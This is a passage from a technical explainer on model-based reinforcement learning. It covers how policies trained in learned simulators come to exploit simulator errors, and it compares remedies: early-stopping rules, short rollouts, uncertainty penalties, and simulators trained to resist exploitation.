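The left side is the gain in proxy score per unit of change in behaviour. $M$ removes the part of the reward that no change of policy can affect.

A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy gains $\cos\varphi$ times the length of $MR_1$ per unit of change in behaviour. The true reward may be up to $\theta$ further from the step, so the step could lower the true score if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Training therefore stops when the gain per unit would fall below $\sin\theta$ times the length of $MR_1$. If $\theta = 30°$ and $MR_1$ has length 1, this threshold is 0.5. A step that changes behaviour by 3 units and gains 1.8 proxy points passes, at 0.6 per unit. If the next step gains only 1.2 points for the same change,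 or 0.4 per unit, training stops before taking it.

If the limit on the angle is correct, the true score never falls before the rule stops training. If the gain per unit also shrinks steadily during training, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true score. If the limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

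Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, where they could calculate everything. Without the rule, the true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The true score never fell when they used it, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to stop training if any permitted true reward could fall, even when the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

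#### Does the guarantee cover errors in dynamics?

The rule suits a simulator with accurate transitions and a learned reward. Errors in the transitions are harder to fit into it. They can be rewritten as errors in the reward, by the same kind of sum that proves the simulation lemma. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the real return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The policy's real score equals its score in the simulator under the corrected reward

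$$\tilde R^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\,V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\,V^\pi(s')\Big)$$

The correction depends on $\pi$, so it changes as the policy trains. Karwowski and colleagues' proof needs a single true reward that stays fixed.

The guarantee fails in this small example. A player can take a long route worth half a point, or a shortcut. In the simulator, the shortcut leads to a room worth one point. In reality, it leads to a different room, where one button earns a point and the other earns nothing. An early policy takes the shortcut half the time and, in the real room, presses the button that earns a point, so it scores 0.75 in both environments. After an update, it always takes the shortcut, but the change in its weights also makes it press the wrong button in the real room. Its score rises to 1 in the simulator and falls to 0 in reality.

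The rule allows this update for any $\theta$ below 90 degrees, because the simulated visits moved exactly in the direction of the simulated reward. The room with the buttons never appears in the simulator, so no reward based on simulated visits could reveal the change.

A version for dynamics errors would need a limit on how much the gap can grow from one copy to the next. The simulation lemma gives one, but it is usually so loose that training would stop almost immediately. Karwowski and colleagues' rule also needs the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large environment. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining why a shrinking virtual gain is a warning sign than for choosing the epoch at which to stop training a neural policy.

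### Testing a rule before relying on it

An engineer can try out a stopping rule by treating one simulator as reality. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to test methods for choosing among simulators of a hopping robot. One simulator produces the recordings and the "true" scores, which are hidden from the method being tested. The paper also checks that the scores vary enough between simulators and between policies, since otherwise even a random choice would look accurate.

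To test a stopping rule, the engineer would fit new simulators to recordings from the stand-in, train policies in them, and compare the epoch the rule chooses with the epoch at which the policy performs best in the stand-in. A rule that fails this test is unlikely to work in reality, but one that passes could still fail there, because the stand-in lacks any event missing from the original recordings.

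| Rule | Data needed | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau in the virtual score | Virtual rollouts | The end of virtual gains | Exploits keep the score rising past the real peak |
| New starting states, same simulator | Starting states kept out of training | A policy that suits only its old starts | The simulator repeats its errors from every start |
| Fixed number of updates | A number tuned on a similar task | Nothing about the current run | The peak moves when the simulator or task changes |
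| Vote of the training ensemble | Several simulators, which can share recordings | Gains that appear in only a few simulators | Shared errors, or a policy that exploits most of the ensemble |
| Held-out simulator | One more simulator, preferably from separate recordings | Gains that depend on the training simulators' own errors | Both sets of recordings have the same blind spots |
| Offline policy evaluation | Recordings that cover the new policy's actions | A fall in the estimated real score | The policy leaves the recorded data |
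| Simulator's validation loss | Held-out recordings | Poor predictions in recorded situations | Control can collapse as the loss improves, and the loss says nothing about the policy's epoch |
| Karwowski and colleagues' rule | Visit frequencies and a limit on the reward error | Steps that could lower the true score | It stops too early, or its guarantee fails because the transitions are wrong |

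## Reducing exploitation so that stopping matters less

Early stopping limits the damage from exploitation but doesn't make the simulator harder to exploit. Several methods instead change the conditions that make long training harmful.

How much early stopping can save depends on how far the gap between the virtual and real scores moves during training. Suppose the gap always stays within a band $w$ points wide. An engineer who ignores the real score and keeps the copy with the highest virtual score then loses at most $w$ points compared with the best copy:

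$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{kept}}) \le G(\pi_{\text{kept}}) - G(\pi_{\text{best}}) \le w$$

In the two-process model, training for too long in the ordinary simulator eventually leaves performance 368 points below its peak. If exploits could reduce performance by at most 50 points instead of 600, the peak would move from epoch 142 to about epoch 284, and unlimited training would leave performance only about 21 points below it. There would still be a best stopping epoch, but missing it would hardly matter.

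### Short rollouts from real states

Small prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout, so one remedy is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, do this with MBPO, or model-based policy optimization. The program doesn't play the whole task in the simulator. It starts many short rollouts from states that the real environment has already produced:

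1. Fit an ensemble of simulators to all the real data collected so far.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
3. Pick stored states at random and run the current policy from each one for $k$ simulated steps. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, refitting the simulators at regular intervals.

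In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, real episodes last up to 1,000 steps, but simulated rollouts in the best-performing schedule last at most 15. The policy can still learn to plan further ahead because MBPO also trains a network to estimate the return that follows each state and action. Ha and Schmidhuber's search method has no such network, and most of its controllers would survive a 15-step rollout, so rollouts that short would give it little basis for ranking them.

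#### Why a short rollout can be better than none

Janner and colleagues derive a lower limit on the real score that depends on the rollout length. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy's choice of actions and that of the policy that collected the data. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the simulator's single-step error in the situations that the current policy reaches. After simplification, the limit is

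$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{branch}} - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return when the older policy acts in the real environment up to a branching point and the current policy then takes $k$ simulated steps. Longer rollouts shrink the $\varepsilon_\pi$ term, because more of the data reflects what the current policy would do. They also increase the $\varepsilon_m$ term, because there are more predictions to get wrong. One more step improves the limit as long as

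$$\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.10$, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the simulator's error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, so the policy should learn from real data alone.

An earlier version of the limit assumed the worst about the simulator's error under a changed policy, so the best rollout length was always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. It grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data, and they use this result to justify using the simulator at all.

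#### The check for exploitation

On Hopper, MBPO performed best when the rollout length rose gradually from 1 step to 15, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the score that the same policy-training method reached after 3 million without a simulator.

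Janner and colleagues also ran a trained Hopper policy in both the simulator and the real environment. The returns were highly correlated, and from this they concluded that a policy trained on short enough rollouts may not exploit the simulator at all. In their other tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would have made it overestimate the return.

The model's underestimation of real returns is stronger evidence against exploitation than the correlation between model and real returns on Hopper. The Hopper plot shows cumulative reward, and two totals that both rise over time will correlate even if the simulator is poor. The comparison also uses trained policies, so it can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. And because MBPO keeps collecting real data, short rollouts may not be the only reason exploitation appears low.

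The engineer still has to limit the number of policy updates per real step. In the comparison of MBPO with AMPO, raising that number slightly lowered MBPO's performance. Short rollouts also protect less against exploitation when the recordings are fixed. In Take Cover, very few rollouts could start from the late situations that a good controller reaches, because the recorded games were too short. If a rollout ends in an unfamiliar state, the network's estimate of future returns is unreliable, and the policy can learn to seek out states where that estimate is too high.

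### Fresh data between rounds of training

New real data can correct an exploit after the policy has found it. If a controller has learned to make simulated fireballs fade, the fireballs will keep coming in real games, and the next simulator can learn from those games. But the simulator is fixed between collections, so the policy can still train in it for too long. Kieto's policies collapsed even though the simulator was refitted regularly. The engineer therefore has to decide how much to train the policy before collecting more real data.

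Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a second program to make this decision. Their method, AutoMBPO, adds a *hyper-controller* that watches an MBPO run and regularly adjusts four settings:

- the share of real data in each policy update
- whether to refit the simulators
- the number of policy updates per real step
- the length of the simulated rollouts

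Its inputs include the amount of real data so far, the simulators' validation loss, how fast the policy is changing and the policy's score in the real environment. Its reward is the average real return, so it learns by trial and error which schedules lead to good policies.

AutoMBPO did better than MBPO with its original settings on six simulated-robot tasks, each run with ten seeds. In all six, the hyper-controller increased the share of real data as training went on. On Hopper, it also reduced the number of policy updates once the policy was close to its final performance. This reduction is consistent with late policy training bringing more risk than benefit, but the pattern wasn't general. When the hyper-controller could change only the number of policy updates, it helped on Hopper and failed on the four-legged robot. Changing only the share of real data kept much of the benefit on almost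 every task.

Lai and colleagues left rollout length out of the schedule for three of the six tasks because even two-step rollouts had made performance worse in preliminary tests.

AutoMBPO needs a lot of real data. Each practice episode for the hyper-controller is an entire MBPO run from scratch, and the published learning curves leave out this data because the hyper-controllers had already finished training. To reduce the amount needed, Lai and colleagues trained the hyper-controller on only the early part of each run. On the four-legged robot, it practised on runs of 50 episodes and then controlled runs of 150. The method learns how much to train the policy, so nobody has to choose the amount by hand, but it still needs real scores to learn from.

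#### Overfitting of the simulator

Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard (2023), in *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio*, describe a method for adjusting how often the simulator trains on the growing set of recordings. This is easy to confuse with early stopping of the policy. The program sets aside 3,000 real steps out of about every 100,000 as validation data and measures the simulator's loss on them every 500 steps. If the loss has fallen since the last check, the program makes simulator updates 1.3 times as frequent. Otherwise, it makes them less frequent by the same factor.

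Adding this rule to DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, raised a summary score that ignores the best and worst quarters of runs by roughly 300% on 26 Atari games with 100,000 real steps each. Much of that gain probably came from training the simulator more, since the rule averaged one update every 3.9 steps and the default is one every 16. Fixed settings of one update every two or four steps did about as well, and one update per step did worse. The rule's benefit is that it finds a good rate in a single run, without a search over many.

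The rule doesn't use the policy's real score. If the policy exploits an error that the validation data doesn't cover, the validation loss can keep falling, and the rule will then train the simulator more. Smolyanskiy and Shock saw the validation loss improve while their planner's real score collapsed. Dorka and colleagues treat overfitting of the policy as a separate problem and suggest combining their rule with methods that address it.

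Every loop of this kind ends with a round of policy training, after which no real data is collected. One more round of data collection would test the final policy. If it scores lower in the real environment than the previous round's policy did, the engineer can keep the previous one.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When no new real data is available, the program can lower the simulator's rewards in situations that the simulator may not understand. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

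$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the simulator's uncertainty about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO: the program fits an ensemble once to fixed recordings, then trains the policy on simulated rollouts with the reduced rewards.

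*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. A detector labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves it to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave, and gives it a large negative reward of $-\kappa$. In the practical version, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the detector labels a pair unknown if the predictions of any two simulators in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold.

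#### A numerical example

In this invented example, a policy scores one point for each step it survives. Uncertainty is 0.05 in familiar situations. MOPO's penalty coefficient is $\lambda = 1$, and MOReL halts the rollout and subtracts 100 points when uncertainty exceeds 0.5. Every policy except the plain dodger reaches unfamiliar situations after 500 steps and stays in them.

| Policy | Uncertainty after step 500 | Real score | Virtual score | Score with MOPO's penalty | Score with MOReL's halt |
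|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dodger | 0.05 | 850 | 900 | 855 | 900 |
| Exploit | 0.8 | 300 | 1,500 | 675 | 400 |
| Exploit that the ensemble misses | 0.2 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,275 | 1,500 |
| Skilled dodger in unfamiliar situations | 0.6 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 715 | 400 |

Without a penalty, the exploit scores 600 points higher than the plain dodger in training. With either method, the plain dodger scores higher, although under MOPO this requires a large enough penalty weight. The exploit still scores higher when $\lambda$ is below about 0.77.

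The last two rows show what happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. If all the simulators share a mistake, the estimate stays low and the exploit survives. The estimate can also be too high. In the real environment, the skilled dodger survives 250 steps longer than the plain one, but both methods reject it because it reaches unfamiliar situations, even though the simulator predicts them correctly.

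#### What the guarantee covers

MOPO's guarantee assumes that the uncertainty estimate is an upper bound on the simulator's true error. The learned policy can then be as good as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised virtual score is never higher than the real score, so training raises a lower bound on the real score.

The real score can fall even as its floor rises. For example, the floor could go from 500 to 600 while the real score drops from 800 to 650. The policy would have passed its best stopping epoch, but the damage would be limited because the real score can't fall below the floor. This guarantee fails if the uncertainty estimate is too low, and the real score may then drop below the calculated floor.

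In practice, the estimate is a rule of thumb. The original MOPO experiments used the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble, which mostly measures how random the predicted outcome is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, describes the penalty as typically based on disagreement within the ensemble, which measures what the networks haven't learned for lack of data. The two measures can differ greatly. In a dice game, a penalty on the predicted spread of outcomes would discourage a policy from rolling dice even if the simulator modeled them perfectly.

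*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes a common problem that is the opposite of exploitation, in which MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings include expert behaviour. A smaller $\lambda$ might help, but without real tests, $\lambda$ is as hard to choose as a temperature or dropout rate.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to robots that learn from fixed recordings. It penalises only the uncertainty that comes from missing data, and combines the penalty with a training method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Smaller updates should make a decline easier to catch between saved copies, though they didn't delay the collapse in Kieto's game.

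Some recent methods end a rollout when it enters an uncertain region, without adding a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends the policy to a final state where every reward is zero. In Take Cover, this would be enough to deter the policy, because it would lose all the points it could have earned by surviving. But in a task that subtracts one point per step until the robot reaches its goal, ending early would stop the losses, so the policy might learn to look for uncertain states.

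#### Discarding unreliable rollouts

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discards suspicious simulated rollouts before the policy learns from them and leaves the rest unchanged. It adds five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts an encoded version of the next observation. The variance among the five predictions is the uncertainty $u$.

Uncertainty normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so the program keeps a separate running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step $t$. It flags a state if

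$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states have flags. A rollout that is briefly uncertain therefore stays in the training data.

The same variance also serves as a bonus reward, which sends the policy towards uncertain states. This bonus is the reverse of MOPO's penalty and makes sense only because the policy later visits those states in the real environment, where the simulator can learn from them. With fixed recordings, it would encourage the behaviour that MOPO's penalty is meant to prevent.

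After 100,000 training steps in the CARLA driving simulator, the method earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. Its cars drove 502 metres instead of 391, and their crashes were about as severe per metre. The filter and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 separately in CARLA, and the two together did best. On six robot tasks, the method's average score was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. The tests favour the method somewhat, since Liu, Peng and colleagues chose robot tasks and Atari games on which DreamerV3 was weak.

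These are real scores, so the method helped, but they don't show whether it prevented a late decline. The filter has a weakness here because its threshold is relative to other recent rollouts. If the whole policy drifts slowly into unfamiliar situations, the running mean rises too, and the filter may flag no more states than before.

### Simulators trained to resist exploitation

The methods above change how the policy uses the simulator. It is also possible to train the simulator itself with exploitation in mind.

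#### A game between simulator and policy

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri treat simulator training as a game against an opposing policy. The opponent looks for the behaviour that makes the virtual and real scores differ most, and the simulator learns to make that difference as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat T}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

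A low average error on the recordings is therefore not enough, because a large gap for even one policy counts against the simulator.

Searching directly for the worst policy would be hard. Dann, Mansour and Mohri show that the program can instead train a policy in the real environment to collect prediction errors. Its reward at each step is the distance between the simulator's predicted outcomes and the real ones. If $E^*$ is the largest discounted total of errors that any policy can collect, then for every policy

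$$|J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \gamma L_v E^*$$

where $L_v$ limits how sharply the expected return can change between nearby states. Suppose the worst policy collects 0.2 metres of error in total, $L_v$ is 5 points per metre and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The gap is then always between about −1 and 1 point, so keeping the copy with the highest virtual score loses at most 2 points. Early stopping would be pointless in such a simulator.

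The practical algorithm repeats three steps. A *critic*, here a network that learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, estimates where the simulator is wrong. A policy then seeks out those places in the real environment to collect data, and the simulator trains on that data. In a small demonstration, a player has to cross a room through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it downwards. A random policy collected hardly any data in the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind there badly. The critic identified the gap, the next rounds of data came mostly from there, and the finished simulator predicted the wind correctly.

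In a larger test, the algorithm took a million real steps in each of four simple control tasks. New policies then trained entirely in the finished simulators, with no penalty for uncertainty. Averaged over five runs, their real return was close to the best possible in all four tasks. When the data came from a policy that sought ordinary reward and the simulator was trained in the usual way, the new policies failed in three of the four tasks.

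This is some of the best evidence that a better simulator can make long policy training safe. But the two simulators learned from different data as well as by different methods, so wider data may explain much of the improvement. A million steps is also a lot of data for tasks this simple. A policy could probably have learned them in the real environment with no more than that, so the benefit would come from reusing the simulator for other policies. A data-collecting policy that looks for surprising outcomes could also be dangerous on a real robot.

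A separate test measured prediction errors in five simulated environments. Errors were smaller by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 in regions where small differences matter most, such as contact with the ground. On a pendulum task, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so the simulator lost some accuracy where it mattered less. In this test, the program could query the result of any action from any state, which is possible in software but not with a physical machine.

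#### Repairs from human judgement

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose RENEW, a method for repairing a finished simulator without new real data. A person compares two simulated segments and chooses the more physically realistic one. The wording of the question matters because someone asked to choose the segment with better task performance might pick one in which the player arrives sooner by walking through a wall.

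The simulator learns from the answers by comparing how likely it considers each segment. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to the moves in segment $\sigma$, it predicts that the person will prefer segment $A$ to segment $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(A)-\ell(B))}}$$

If the simulator assigns log-probabilities of −12 to $A$ and −10 to $B$, it predicts a 12% chance that the person will choose $A$. If the person chooses $A$, training makes the moves in $A$ more likely relative to those in $B$. RENEW picks most of its segments from states where the simulators in an ensemble disagree, and updates this selection after each round of repairs.

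In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW, and to 93.2% when the segments were chosen at random. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random selection made the simulator worse after 100,000 answers, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random selection can overwrite correct predictions.

Repairing a simulator takes much less data than training one from nothing. A simulator trained only on preferences needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. The answers in these tests came from a program that knew the correct outcome, and people would probably make more mistakes. People could easily spot a player walking through a wall or a fireball fading away, but not slightly wrong friction.

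A simulator with 97.2% accuracy can still be exploited. If a maze had 400 possible moves, the repair would reduce wrong predictions from about 50 to 11, and any of those 11 might still open a shortcut. Without real scores for policies trained after the repair, we can't tell how much longer a policy can safely train in a repaired simulator. A cautious engineer would repeat the repair after each round of policy training and show people the new policy's rollouts.

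### Comparing the methods

| Method | New real data | Main computing cost | Need for accurate uncertainty estimates | What can still go too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | Throughout training | Refitting an ensemble, with 20 to 40 policy updates per real step | Low; the ensemble adds variety but no penalty | Policy updates between real steps |
| AutoMBPO | Throughout training, plus many complete practice runs | The practice runs | Low | Policy training on a task unlike those in the practice runs |
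| Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio | Throughout training, with a small part held out | More frequent simulator updates, if the rule calls for them | None | All policy training |
| MOPO and MOReL | None | One ensemble | High | Exploits that the whole ensemble misses |
| Filtered rollouts (Liu, Peng and colleagues) | Throughout training | Five small extra networks | Moderate; compares rollouts only with recent ones | Slow drift of the whole policy |
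| Policy-aware simulator learning | A large amount, mostly from places where the simulator fails | Training a simulator, a critic and a data-collecting policy | Low, but the critic must find the errors | Policy training where the critic missed an error |
| RENEW | None, but people must compare segments | An ensemble and repeated repairs | Moderate; uncertainty guides the choice of segments | Policy training in the repaired simulator |

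An engineer who can collect real data throughout training has the strongest options. Short rollouts with regular refitting are then a sensible default, because they address both accumulated errors and exploits the policy has already found. Without new data, penalties are the easiest addition, provided the engineer still has the recordings and can fit several simulators to them.

Early stopping remains the main defence when the simulator is fixed, the rollouts are long, the training method searches hard for high reward and no new data is coming in. The published Take Cover controller was trained under all four conditions. Its training used a raised temperature to make exploits less reliable, but had no way to correct them.

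Changing one of the four conditions may be easier than finding the best epoch. An engineer with the original recordings can train more simulators and add a penalty. An engineer who has only a downloaded video model can't refit it, but may be able to start shorter rollouts from real images if the training method can estimate the return beyond the last frame. If the task can only be judged after a thousand steps and no such estimate is available, rollouts have to stay long, and the engineer has to save copies of the policy during training and choose among them.
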